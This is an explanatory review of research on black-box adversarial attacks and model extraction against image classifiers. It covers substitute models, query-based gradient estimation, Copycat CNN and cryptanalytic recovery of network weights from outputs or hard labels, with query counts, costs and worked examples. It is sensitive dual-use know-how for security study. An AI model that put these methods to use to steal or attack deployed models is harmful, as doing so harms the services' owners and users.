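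Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained generators on chest X-rays and on comics, then used them to attack three networks of the kind usually trained on ImageNet. They report success rates of about 88% and 72%, and describe the attack as requiring no knowledge of the target's data or classes. If so, perturbations can transfer even between domains with no subject matter in common.

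Both the training images and the classifier used in training affect how strongly this counts against the need for in-domain images. A generator uses a classifier's gradient to learn which patterns mislead that classifier. Someone who trains a generator on X-rays against a network trained on everyday photographs is therefore still using those photographs indirectly. A clean test would exclude the target's domain from both the generator's training images and the classifier's training data.

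Jalwana and colleagues' main experiment moves toward this by changing the dataset, though not the domain. They trained substitutes on the photographs they had collected, trained perturbation generators against groups of these substitutes, and attacked published ImageNet networks. For comparison, they repeated the attack with substitutes trained on ImageNet itself. The table shows the average drop in the targets' accuracy.

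| Networks used as substitutes | Collected photographs, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.89% | 57.80% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.13% | 67.50% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.11% | 71.93% |

Training the substitutes on the target's dataset made the drop 4 to 14 points larger. Some of that difference may be due to the number of classes rather than the data. With the first group of networks, the drop was 33.63% when the substitutes had learned two classes and 40.33% when they had learned 14, so a substitute with 1,000 classes would probably have done better on any data. Lacking the target's dataset therefore weakens the attack only a little, as Papernot and colleagues also found with handmade digits.

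Querying the target added surprisingly little to the attack. Jalwana and colleagues gradually blended pictures of one class into another, used the target's labels to find where its answer changed, and trained two-class substitutes on 10,000 of these blended pictures per class. This improved the attack by 5.1% over the version without queries.

### Querying the target directly

An attacker who trains no substitute needs no training images, only the picture to alter. Such attacks are an option for an attacker without in-domain images, but they do not show whether a substitute needs in-domain images.

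Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the target's gradient by probing one pixel value at a time, once upwards and once downwards:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)]/(2h).

The vector eᵢ selects pixel value i, h is 0.0001, and f is computed from the probabilities that the target returns. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient once would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues avoid this by updating 128 randomly chosen values at a time. For large photographs, they also search for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit.

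On MNIST, the direct attack misled the target on every image. Attacks computed on substitutes built from 150 seed images misled it on 40.6% with the fast gradient sign method and 33.3% with a stronger method, even though the substitutes had the target's exact architecture. When the goal was a chosen wrong label, the direct attack succeeded 98.9% of the time, and the two substitute attacks succeeded 7.48% and 26.74% of the time, respectively. A direct attack loses nothing in transfer because it computes the perturbation on the target itself.

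The direct attack can take far more queries than the substitute. By the doubling rule, the substitute took about 4,800 queries for all the pictures together. On ImageNet, the direct attack succeeded on 88.9% of photographs with up to 1,500 updates each, or as many as 384,000 queries per photograph.

Random directions reduce the number of queries needed, as they do in data-free training. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used them to make an ImageNet classifier return a chosen wrong label while changing each pixel by at most 0.05, or about 13/255.

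| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the target model returns only its top class, its answer for the original picture does not include the attacker's chosen class, so the attacker has no probability to increase. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the chosen class and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the chosen label. If the model gives no probability either, the attacker adds random noise to the current picture many times and estimates a substitute for the probability by counting how often the chosen label comes back, which takes far more queries. Both versions need a picture of the chosen class, so the attacker may still need an in-domain image besides the one to alter.

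Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the median attack on one picture would cost about $6,500 with hard labels and about $28 with all probabilities.

An attack that accepts any wrong label needs far fewer queries. Zhou and colleagues compared their data-free substitute with a direct search along the decision boundary, using a simple digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's cloud. With hard labels, the search misled the classifier every time and took 671 queries per digit. The substitute took 20 million queries to train but none to attack, and it succeeded on 98.35% of digits with changes of about the same size. It therefore uses fewer queries in total only after about 30,000 digits, three times as many as there are in the MNIST test set.

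Zhou and colleagues reply that how easily an operator can trace the queries matters too, not just how many there are. Each of their training queries is a different image, whereas a direct search sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, which are easier to trace.

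## What it means to copy a model

A direct search gives the attacker images that fool the classifier, but no second model. Someone who wants to stop paying for a classifier, or to sell a rival service, needs a model that can replace it. How closely the replacement must match the original depends on what the attacker wants it for, so "a successful copy" can mean different things in different papers.

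### Four grades of copying

Jagielski and colleagues define four possible goals. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. In it, O is the target, Ô is the copy, and "label" means the most probable class.

| Goal | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | Ô has the same architecture and the same weights as O |
| Functional equivalence | Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x |
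| Fidelity | The highest Pr[label of Ô(x) = label of O(x)], with x drawn from a chosen distribution D_F |
| Task accuracy | The highest Pr[label of Ô(x) = y], with images x and correct classes y drawn from the task's own distribution D_A |

Fidelity is the agreement between a copy and the original model on a specified set of test images, D_F. D_F could consist of ordinary photographs, noise or adversarial examples, and a copy may score well on one kind and badly on another. A functionally equivalent copy scores 100% on all of them.

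If the target makes mistakes, a second model cannot have both perfect fidelity and perfect task accuracy. Suppose the target misreads 5 of 100 digits. A model that reads all 100 correctly has a task accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 95%, because it disagrees with the target on five digits. To reach 100% fidelity, it would have to repeat those five mistakes, which would lower its task accuracy to 95%.

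Functional equivalence also depends on what counts as the output. Doubling every weight of the three-pixel classifier raises its score for the example picture from 0.5 to 1.0 and the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.73. The hard label stays the same for every picture. The doubled model is therefore functionally equivalent to the original if the service returns hard labels, but not if it returns probabilities.

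No attacker can be sure of recovering identical weights from answers alone, because many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers. Most networks in this literature are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. Doubling the unit's own numbers gives max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 2), and halving the 3 to 1.5 cancels the change for every possible picture. Reordering the units in a layer, or adding one that never switches on, doesn't change the answers either. An attacker can therefore learn at most which family of equivalent networks the target belongs to.

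Even a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible to obtain. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with layers of 3k units that respond to only one in pᵏ possible inputs, where p is the number of values a pixel can take. With 256 brightness levels and k = 4, finding the response of a 12-unit layer takes on the order of 4.3 billion queries. They also prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so an efficient method that works for every pair is unlikely to exist. Training probably doesn't produce these worst cases, but anyone who claims to recover networks efficiently has to assume that the target is not one of them.

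### Theft and reconnaissance

Jagielski and colleagues also divide attackers by motive. A thief wants the value of the model itself, which its owner paid to design and train. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a second model to prepare another attack, such as computing adversarial examples or working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

How closely a copy must match the target depends on the attacker's motive. A thief mostly needs the copy to be accurate on the task, and it need not repeat the target's mistakes. An attacker using the copy for reconnaissance needs fidelity, which includes matching those mistakes. Someone preparing adversarial examples needs agreement on altered images, while someone trying to learn about the training records needs it on unaltered images, including unusual ones.

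Purpose distinguishes substitutes from copies better than Correia-Silva and colleagues' sentence about boundaries does. Papernot and colleagues use a substitute to learn about the target so they can attack it, while someone who steals a model does so to avoid paying a fee. Both can use the same method, training a network on the target's labels. Jagielski and colleagues list Copycat CNN under task accuracy and also under fidelity, where they list the substitute method.

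The motive also affects which images the attacker is likely to have. Jagielski and colleagues think a thief would naturally have unlabelled in-domain images, because someone who wants to run the copy has pictures to classify. This reasoning applies to a hospital that wants to stop paying per scan, but not to a reseller.

### Copycat CNN

Copycat CNN tests how well an attacker can copy a model without in-domain images or output probabilities. Correia-Silva and colleagues merged two versions of ImageNet with Microsoft COCO, another public image collection, then removed the duplicates and discarded the labels, which left 3,088,392 images. They sent each image to the target, recorded the hard label, and balanced the classes. They then trained a new network on these labeled images for at most five passes. In their preliminary 2018 version, they assumed that the attacker knew the average of the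 target's training images, which is commonly used to prepare inputs. They dropped this assumption in the 2021 version.

They tried this on seven tasks, using the convolutional architecture VGG-16 for both targets and copies. For comparison, they also trained copies on smaller sets of in-domain images, again labeled by the target. The last two columns give the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the target's.

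| Task (number of classes) | Target's accuracy | In-domain images | Copy from in-domain images | Copy from unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions (101) | 69.2% | 101,104 | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 99.6% | 55,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Facial expressions (7) | 88.7% | 65,660 | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| Everyday objects (9) | 95.2% | 269,100 | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Pedestrians (2) | 99.9% | 19,600 | 98.6% | 99.7% |
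| House numbers (10) | 92.4% | 26,032 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Traffic signs (30) | 97.9% | 30,000 | 84.2% | 100.0% |

Every copy made from the large collection reached at least 96.7% of its target's accuracy. More important to a thief, the copy of the action classifier was more than twice as accurate as a network trained on the 101,104 in-domain action images with their correct labels, though the copy had never trained on that set. The network trained on the correct labels was 29.7% accurate.

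These scores are ratios of accuracies, so they measure success at the task but not agreement between the two models. Correia-Silva and colleagues write that a perfect copy would get the same images right and wrong as the target, but equal accuracy does not guarantee this. On facial expressions, the target was 88.7% accurate and the copy about 87.0%. If the test classes were equally common, the two models could have agreed on between 75.7% and 98.3% of the images. For human actions, the same calculation gives a range of 36% to 98%. The researchers also compared heat maps of the pixels that contributed most to each answer, and found them similar for target and copy in most tasks. This similarity makes the low ends of these ranges implausible, but it does not show how often the models agreed.

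The table also has the weakness that Oliynyk and colleagues pointed out, since the unrelated collection was far larger than any in-domain set (119 times as large for house numbers). The attack did not need the whole collection. Most copies stopped improving at about 100,000 unrelated images, though the one for human actions needed about a million.

The images are also not entirely "unrelated" to some of the tasks. Correia-Silva and colleagues describe removing duplicates from the collection, but not removing pictures of the things the target classifies. ImageNet and COCO contain many pictures of cats, cars and people, which the object and pedestrian classifiers were built to recognise. The results on digits and traffic signs are better evidence that a model can be copied without in-domain images.

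The attack also worked on a commercial service, Microsoft's Emotion API, which names the expression on a face. One million queries cost about $1,000 and gave a copy with 90.3% of the service's accuracy. The copy reached 96.2% with 1.5 million queries and 96.4% with three million. The researchers estimate that paying people to label the 55,629 faces in their own training set would have cost more than the million queries, at $1,900, even without the cost of finding the faces. They suggest that services could deter copying by charging more than labelling would cost. Microsoft had raised its price from $0.10 per 1,000 images in 2018 to $1.00.

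An attacker who does not know the target's architecture may get a less accurate copy. When Correia-Silva and colleagues copied the same targets into AlexNet, an older and weaker network, the copies reached between 78.0% and 99.2% of the target's accuracy. Most of the loss came from AlexNet itself, since the copies reached at least 92.9% of the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on the target's own data. On pedestrians, the copy was more accurate than that AlexNet.

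### Better answers and fewer queries

Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019, uses a similar collection of natural images but trains the copy on the target's probabilities for every class. According to Correia-Silva and colleagues, the experiments covered four datasets and mostly used a ResNet-34 with pretrained weights. The attacker chose images at random or with reinforcement learning. The copies reached more than 77% of the target's performance, and more complex architectures made better copies. The lower figure does not mean that probabilities are less useful than hard labels, because the tasks, the number of queries and the networks all differed. Knockoff Nets also included tests in which the attacker had the target's own training images without their labels.

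Unlabelled in-domain images can replace most of the queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all of the target's training images without their labels, and let the attacker query the target on only a few of them. They used MixMatch, a semi-supervised learning method that guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains a network on those guesses along with the few labelled images. They compared it with ordinary training on the queried images alone.

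| Task | Queries | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MixMatch | Agreement, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% | 96.38% |
| House numbers | 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 88.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 93.99% |

MixMatch with 250 queries did better than ordinary training with 4,000 queries on both tasks. The house-number copy reached 98.4% of its target's accuracy, close to the 99.0% that Copycat CNN reached with more than three million images. But the attacker needed tens of thousands of in-domain pictures, and in this test they were the same pictures the target had trained on. A real attacker would have to collect similar ones and would probably do somewhat worse.

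Copying a model's answers helps less when the attacker already has good labels. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Its five most probable classes included the right one for 97.2% of ImageNet test images. The attacker used a tenth of the ImageNet training set, about 130,000 pictures. A large network trained on their public labels scored 83.5% by the same measure, and training it on the target's probabilities instead raised this to 84.8%. Adding a side task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, made use of the remaining pictures and raised the score to 86.2%. The same side task with public labels gave 85.1%, so the target's answers added about one percentage point. The attacker's network had learned something from the private images, but it still scored 11 points below the target.

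Randomness in training also limits how faithful a trained copy can be. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, under conditions far more favorable than in any real attack. Copies matched the target on 93.4% of test images. This rose to only 93.7% when the copies also shared the target's starting weights and image order, leaving tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic as the only source of difference. Agreement was lower on altered images. The limit varies with the task, and copies of the house-number classifier reached well above 94% agreement. But more queries alone will not make a trained copy functionally equivalent to the target.

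Developers of language models have described the same kind of theft, usually calling it distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, may have inappropriately distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The practice OpenAI and Anthropic describe is closest to copying for task accuracy, because a rival gains from a model that can do the same work and has little need for it to reproduce the original's every answer.

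### Solving for the weights

An attacker can avoid the randomness of training by calculating the weights directly. This works for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. The slope of the output with respect to the image stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The slope then changes abruptly, and the size of the change reveals that unit's weights.

Suppose the target takes two pixels and returns

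f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The attacker does not know these numbers but can read the output of f exactly. The attacker measures the slope of f along a straight line through the input space and finds a kink at (1, 1), where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is zero.

The attacker next measures the slope just on either side of the kink. Along x₁ it is 1 below the kink and 7 above, a difference of 6. Along x₂ it is −2 below and 1 above, a difference of 3. The other unit is on throughout, so its contribution cancels, and the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. To compare their signs, the attacker moves both pixels together. The slope changes by 3, whereas weights of the same sign would change it by 9, so the weights have opposite signs and are proportional to 2 and −1. Because the unit's sum is zero at (1, 1), its constant is −1 on the same scale.

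The attacker still cannot tell whether the unit is on where 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is positive or where it is negative. The kink looks the same either way, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by the linear term z, which the rest of the network might supply. Jagielski and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by finding an input at which every unit's sum is zero, then changing that input in two opposite directions that affect only one unit's sum. The output changes only in the direction that turns the unit on. Once all the units are known, the attacker can find the last layer by solving a system of linear equations.

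They used this to recover networks with a single hidden layer. Copying an MNIST classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test digits. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the labels differed on two digits. The errors arose because about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which made the unit's constant and everything calculated from it wrong too. Keeping the recovered weights and training the remaining parameters corrected most of the errors, and in the worst case raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%.

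Deeper networks are harder to copy because a kink may come from any layer and the attacker cannot directly set the inputs of a hidden unit. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher. The attacker collects many kinks and solves each one as though it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer unit give the same solution, while those from deeper layers give solutions that match no others, so the attacker can discard them. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any picture and treat the second layer as the new first layer.

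Copying a network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. The networks with several hidden layers had at most about 4,000 parameters. Working out on which side of its boundary each unit was active took time that could grow exponentially with the number of units. The attack also needed the target's raw output to 64-bit precision, so a service that returned only hard labels would have stopped it.

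### Weights from hard labels

A hard label has no slope and therefore no kinks, but the decision boundary bends where it crosses inputs at which a unit switches on or off. The boundary is flat within any region where no unit switches.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) proposed the first attack of this kind that in theory achieves functional equivalence, but it took exponential time and worked only for a limited range of networks. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) found a much faster way to use the creases.

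For a picture with three pixels, the boundary is a sheet of flat pieces inside a cube, and each first-layer unit switches along a flat plane. The attacker finds a point on the sheet by taking two pictures with different labels and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The attacker then follows a straight line along the sheet until the sheet bends away from it. Measuring the tilt of the flat pieces on both sides of the bend gives the line where they meet, which must lie in the plane of the unit that switches there.

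One line does not determine the plane, which could still rotate around it. A second crease from the same unit, elsewhere on the sheet, gives another line in the same plane, and together the two lines determine it. Two unrelated lines in space almost never share a plane, so the attacker can also tell which creases come from the same unit. The plane gives the unit's weights, up to scale and sign.

To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues move the input away from the crease in both directions and measure the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That bend tends to be closer on the side where the unit is on, because the unit's changing value feeds into later units and makes them switch sooner. The difference is modest and sometimes favors the wrong side, so the attacker repeats the measurement from many creases and takes a majority vote.

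They applied the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 52% accuracy, and concluded that the shape of the decision boundary alone determines all the weights. An attacker who had the exact boundaries of a network of this type could therefore work out the model, which bears on the claim that Papernot and colleagues copied boundaries but not the model.

The experiment was not a complete attack, however. It assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, calculated slopes from the target's real weights to save time, and left out sorting the creases by unit, which would have taken weeks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a further obstacle, which is that some units in trained networks are on for practically every input. Such a unit produces no crease, yet it affects everything after it,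 and finding an input that switches it off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. A unit that is always on passes its sum through unchanged, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. Their remedy is to recover the combined weights from the creases in that layer. The copy then gives the target's answers as long as the unit stays on.

In September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reported the first complete hard-label recovery of trained deep networks without access to the target's internals. It replaced the walks along the boundary with a calculation on creases the attacker has already collected, so finding the signs takes no extra queries. The targets were classifiers of digits and clothing with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack recovered every unit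 except those that were off for at least 99% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also improves how the signs are found, using the tilt of the boundary on either side of a crease.

Those inputs were Gaussian noise, not images of digits or clothing. The recovered weights were accurate to about five decimal places, so agreement should be good on real images too. The missing units leave some doubt, because a unit that almost never switches on for noise may switch on often for images of sevens.

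The number of queries is a more serious limitation. Copying the smaller networks, which have about 13,500 parameters, took roughly 5 billion queries, and copying the larger ones took more than 100 billion. At the Emotion API's price of $1 per 1,000 images, copying one of the smaller networks would cost about $5 million. A thief would do far better to train a copy, and so would most attackers on reconnaissance, since Papernot and colleagues needed only 6,400 queries to train a substitute that misled commercial digit classifiers most of the time.

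Researchers are also extending weight recovery to the convolutional networks that real image classifiers use. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) introduces faster ways to sort creases by unit, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) propose a complete attack on convolutional networks that return only hard labels. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, show that the attacker can work it out from the recovered weights. For example, a convolutional unit with a 3-by-3 filter has nonzero weights only in a 3-by-3 patch of the picture, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the filter moves at each step. They recovered the exact architecture of every convolutional network they tested, with few additional queries.

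The hard-label attacks of Carlini and colleagues and of Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any list of numbers and that the target calculates with high precision. An ordinary image service accepts files with 256 brightness levels per pixel, which are too coarse for the tiny steps needed to locate a crease. These attacks would therefore not work on the service without changes, even with an unlimited budget.

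## Copying boundaries and copying the model compared

The exact boundaries of a hard-label classifier determine its answer to every image. Carlini and colleagues concluded that for ReLU networks, the boundaries also determine the weights. Correia-Silva and colleagues therefore seem to contradict themselves when they write that the substitute method copies the target's boundaries but not the model.

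The objection holds for complete and exact boundaries, which no substitute has. Papernot and colleagues designed their method for attackers who can send only a few thousand queries. Substitutes and most stolen models both approximate the target, so the comparison depends on whether an approximation that works for one purpose also works for the other.

### What each goal requires

Let T be the target, S the second model, x an image and y its correct class. Write δ_S(x) for the change that the attacker computes on S in order to mislead it. Then

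agreement = Pr[S(x) = T(x)]

transfer rate = Pr[T(x + δ_S(x)) ≠ y].

The labels that S gives appear in the first formula but not in the second, which depends on S only through the change δ_S. With the fast gradient sign method, that change depends only on the signs of S's gradient at x.

Someone who wants to replace the target needs S to put the images that customers send on the correct side of the boundary, and the slopes at those images don't matter. Making adversarial examples requires slopes that point the right way at the images to be altered, but wrong labels are tolerable. In practice, correct labels and correct slopes tend to go together, since a model that labels many varied images correctly has usually learned something about which pixels matter. But neither guarantees the other, as two very small classifiers show.

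### Two counterexamples

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and only two inputs occur. The input (1, 1) belongs to class A and (−1, −1) belongs to class B, and they are equally common. The target uses x₁ as its score and outputs A when the score is positive and B when it is negative.

A thief trains a copy that uses x₂ as its score. The copy labels both inputs correctly, so its task accuracy and its agreement with the target are both 100%. The fast gradient sign method, applied to the copy, changes only x₂ because the copy's slope along x₁ is zero. With ε = 1.2, the inputs become (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0.2), and the copy mislabels both. Their x₁ values are still 1 and −1, so the target labels both correctly and the transfer rate is 0%. A larger ε or many small steps would not raise it.

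Another attacker has a substitute with the score x₁ + 1.5. The score is 2.5 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the substitute labels both A. The second input's correct class is B, so the substitute is right half the time. To mislead the substitute, the attack lowers x₁ from 1 to −0.2 for the first input and raises it from −1 to 0.2 for the second. The target mislabels both altered inputs, so the transfer rate is 100%.

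| Model | Score | Agreement with the target | Transfer rate at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | x₂ | 100% | 0% |
| Substitute | x₁ + 1.5 | 50% | 100% |

An attacker using the substitute needs to know the correct class of the second input. If the attacker relied on the substitute's wrong answer, A, the attack would push x₁ down to −2.2, further into the region the target classifies as B. The attacker can get the correct label by querying the target once.

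The target's boundary is the line x₁ = 0. The copy's boundary crosses it at a right angle, while the substitute's runs parallel to it at a distance of 1.5. The substitute works because its boundary has the same orientation as the target's, even though it is in the wrong place. "Copying the boundaries" is therefore more than a substitute needs, at least when the perturbation is large enough to reach the target's boundary. Here that takes an ε above 1, which is a big change for inputs this simple.

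The examples prove that neither score implies the other, but they don't show how often real models score high on one and low on the other. The copy uses the wrong number, and its labels match the target's only because x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data. One query at (1, −1) would reveal the error. An attacker training a substitute alters images before sending them to the target, which can similarly separate features that normally occur together. Real models can also rely on different evidence for the same labels. Two accurate models did so in the experiment on 3s and 7s published by Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues in 2017, and adversarial examples stopped transferring between them.

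### A complete copy is also a substitute

If a copy gives the same label as the target on every possible input, any altered image that the copy mislabels gets the same wrong label from the target. Attacks that aim for a chosen label therefore transfer too.

Jagielski and colleagues computed adversarial examples on copies of networks whose first-layer weights they had recovered by calculation. They used 20 small steps and changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on digits and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Every example transferred to the original network, for networks with 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. The largest recovered digit classifier matched its target on 99.31% of ordinary test images, so a slightly imperfect copy was enough for the examples to transfer.

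Most stolen models are much less complete than this, but their agreement with the target on altered images can still guarantee that some of those images mislead the target. If 99% of the altered images mislead the stolen model, and the two models agree on 70% of the altered images, then at least 69% must mislead the target, because the two groups overlap by at least that much. The usual test of a stolen model gives no such guarantee, because it measures agreement on unaltered images.

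### Agreement falls on altered images

The gap between the two kinds of agreement can be wide. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks on the same labelled Fashion-MNIST images and measured their agreement on ordinary test images, adversarial examples and random pixels.

| What the training runs shared, besides the data | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
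| Image order | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The networks disagreed on about 7% of ordinary images but on 26% to 35% of the adversarial ones. Giving them the same starting weights and image order raised agreement by only 0.3 percentage points on ordinary images, but by 6.5 points on adversarial ones. Training data like these largely determine how a network labels ordinary images, but its labels for slightly altered images depend much more on chance.

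These figures differ from transfer rates because the researchers computed the adversarial examples on the target, with changes of up to 25/255, whereas an attacker using a substitute computes them on the substitute. Two networks also count as disagreeing when they give different wrong labels, which would still be a success for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. The 65% figure is far above the 10% that guessing would give, so a model that copies the target's answers on ordinary images well also learns a good deal about its answers on altered ones.

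### Traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested how well the same second models met both goals, and on traffic signs the best way to choose queries depended on the goal. Each attack started from 430 real photographs, ten for each type of sign, and sent about 110,000 queries.

One strategy uses the second model's gradient to move each picture towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The other doesn't use the second model and randomly shifts the colours of the whole picture. To measure transfer, the researchers altered the seed photographs by up to 64/255 per pixel, trying nine target labels for each.

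| Source of the extra queries | Agreement | Transfer to a chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| None, real photographs only | 32.0% | 16.9% |
| Steps towards random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The original substitute method | 16.9% | 41.1% |

The colour shifts gave the best copy, and the steps towards random classes gave by far the best substitute. Even the original method, which agreed with the target about a quarter as much as the colour-shift model, had a higher transfer rate. ("Agreement" here is an F-score averaged over the 43 classes. For each class it combines the share of the second model's labels that the target confirms with the share of the target's labels that the second model finds, so it is not a plain percentage of images.)

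The strategies in the table also differed in step size, which was 64/255 for steps towards random classes and about 25/255 for colour shifts. This difference does not explain the reversal, which remained when the researchers gave both strategies a step of 25.5/255 and returned only hard labels. Steps towards random classes then had 50.8% agreement and a 76.3% transfer rate, while colour shifts had 63.9% agreement and a 9.5% transfer rate.

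The results probably differ because the two strategies explore different changes to the picture. A colour shift changes every pixel's red value by one amount, its green by another and its blue by a third, so it can move a picture in only three independent directions, out of 3,072 for an image of this size. From the target's answers to these pictures, the second model learns to ignore lighting, which helps because, as Juuti and colleagues suggest, the seed photographs sometimes differed sharply in contrast. But it learns little about which individual pixels matter. Steps towards another class move the pixels in much the same way as the final attack does, and in the first comparison a single step was as large as the final perturbation.

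The difference would hardly have mattered to an attacker who accepts any wrong label. With equal steps and hard labels, all of the adversarial examples from the first strategy misled the target, compared with 98.4% of those from the second. The goals also conflicted less on digits, where colour shifts were worse for both. But on digits too, agreement predicted transfer poorly once agreement was high. When the improved method replaced the original, agreement rose from 95.1% to 97.9%, while transfer to a chosen label rose from 10.6% to 39.3%.

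### Probabilities and architecture

In the seed experiments by Juuti and colleagues, using probabilities instead of hard labels hardly improved agreement, but with 50 seeds per class it raised transfer to a chosen label from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on traffic signs. Probabilities give information about how close an image is to changing class, and so about the slopes an attack needs. A thief who wants only the right labels can mostly do without this information, which is consistent with the high accuracy Copycat CNN reached from hard labels.

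Juuti and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with one to five layers and attacked each with second models of all five designs. For agreement, a second model at least as complex as the target almost always worked better, and a simpler one could end with lower agreement than it started with. Transfer was usually lower when the second model was either simpler or more complex than the target. Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 19 had a lower transfer rate than the matching pair. Two of those drops were under 1%, but the other 17 were at least 24.8% of the matching pair's rate. Against a two-layer target, for example, a matching second model had a transfer rate of 64.6%, and a five-layer one about 25%.

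An attacker who does not know the target's architecture should therefore use a large network to copy the target's answers, but try to guess the architecture when the goal is to attack it. This is hard to reconcile with Papernot and colleagues' claim that the architecture matters little. They tested that claim with changes of 0.4 per pixel, compared with about 0.25 here. Larger changes can work with less accurate slopes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

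### Accuracy and transfer

After attacking the traffic-sign classifier, Papernot and colleagues remarked that a substitute's accuracy was not strongly correlated with its transfer rate. If that is right in general, it supports the view that making a substitute and copying a model are different goals. But they based the remark on three substitutes, one of which was less accurate than the other two and transferred at least as well.

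Their experiment with nine substitutes for a digit classifier is a better test, and it seems at first to contradict them. Across all nine, accuracy and transfer rate have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. Chance would rarely produce a correlation that high with nine points.

The correlation comes from differences between types of network, however.

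| Substitutes | Accuracy | Transfer rate at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own architecture (1) | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Other convolutional networks (5) | 74.7% to 79.2% | 61.2% to 66.0% |
| Networks without convolutional layers (3) | 69.0% to 71.3% | 43.5% to 54.5% |

The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is −0.26 among the five convolutional networks that differ from the target, and about −0.01 among the three networks without convolutional layers. So a suitable architecture improved both accuracy and transfer, but among networks of the same general type, attacks made on more accurate substitutes did not tend to transfer better. Of the five convolutional networks, the one with the second-highest accuracy had the lowest transfer rate.

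With only five points, a correlation would have to be about 0.88 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation, and this one is −0.26. The five accuracies also lie within five percentage points of one another, which would hide a moderate relationship. Over a wider range, higher accuracy may well raise the transfer rate a little. The more accurate of the two substitutes for MetaMind's classifier also had the higher transfer rate, though the two also differed in their seeds and number of queries.

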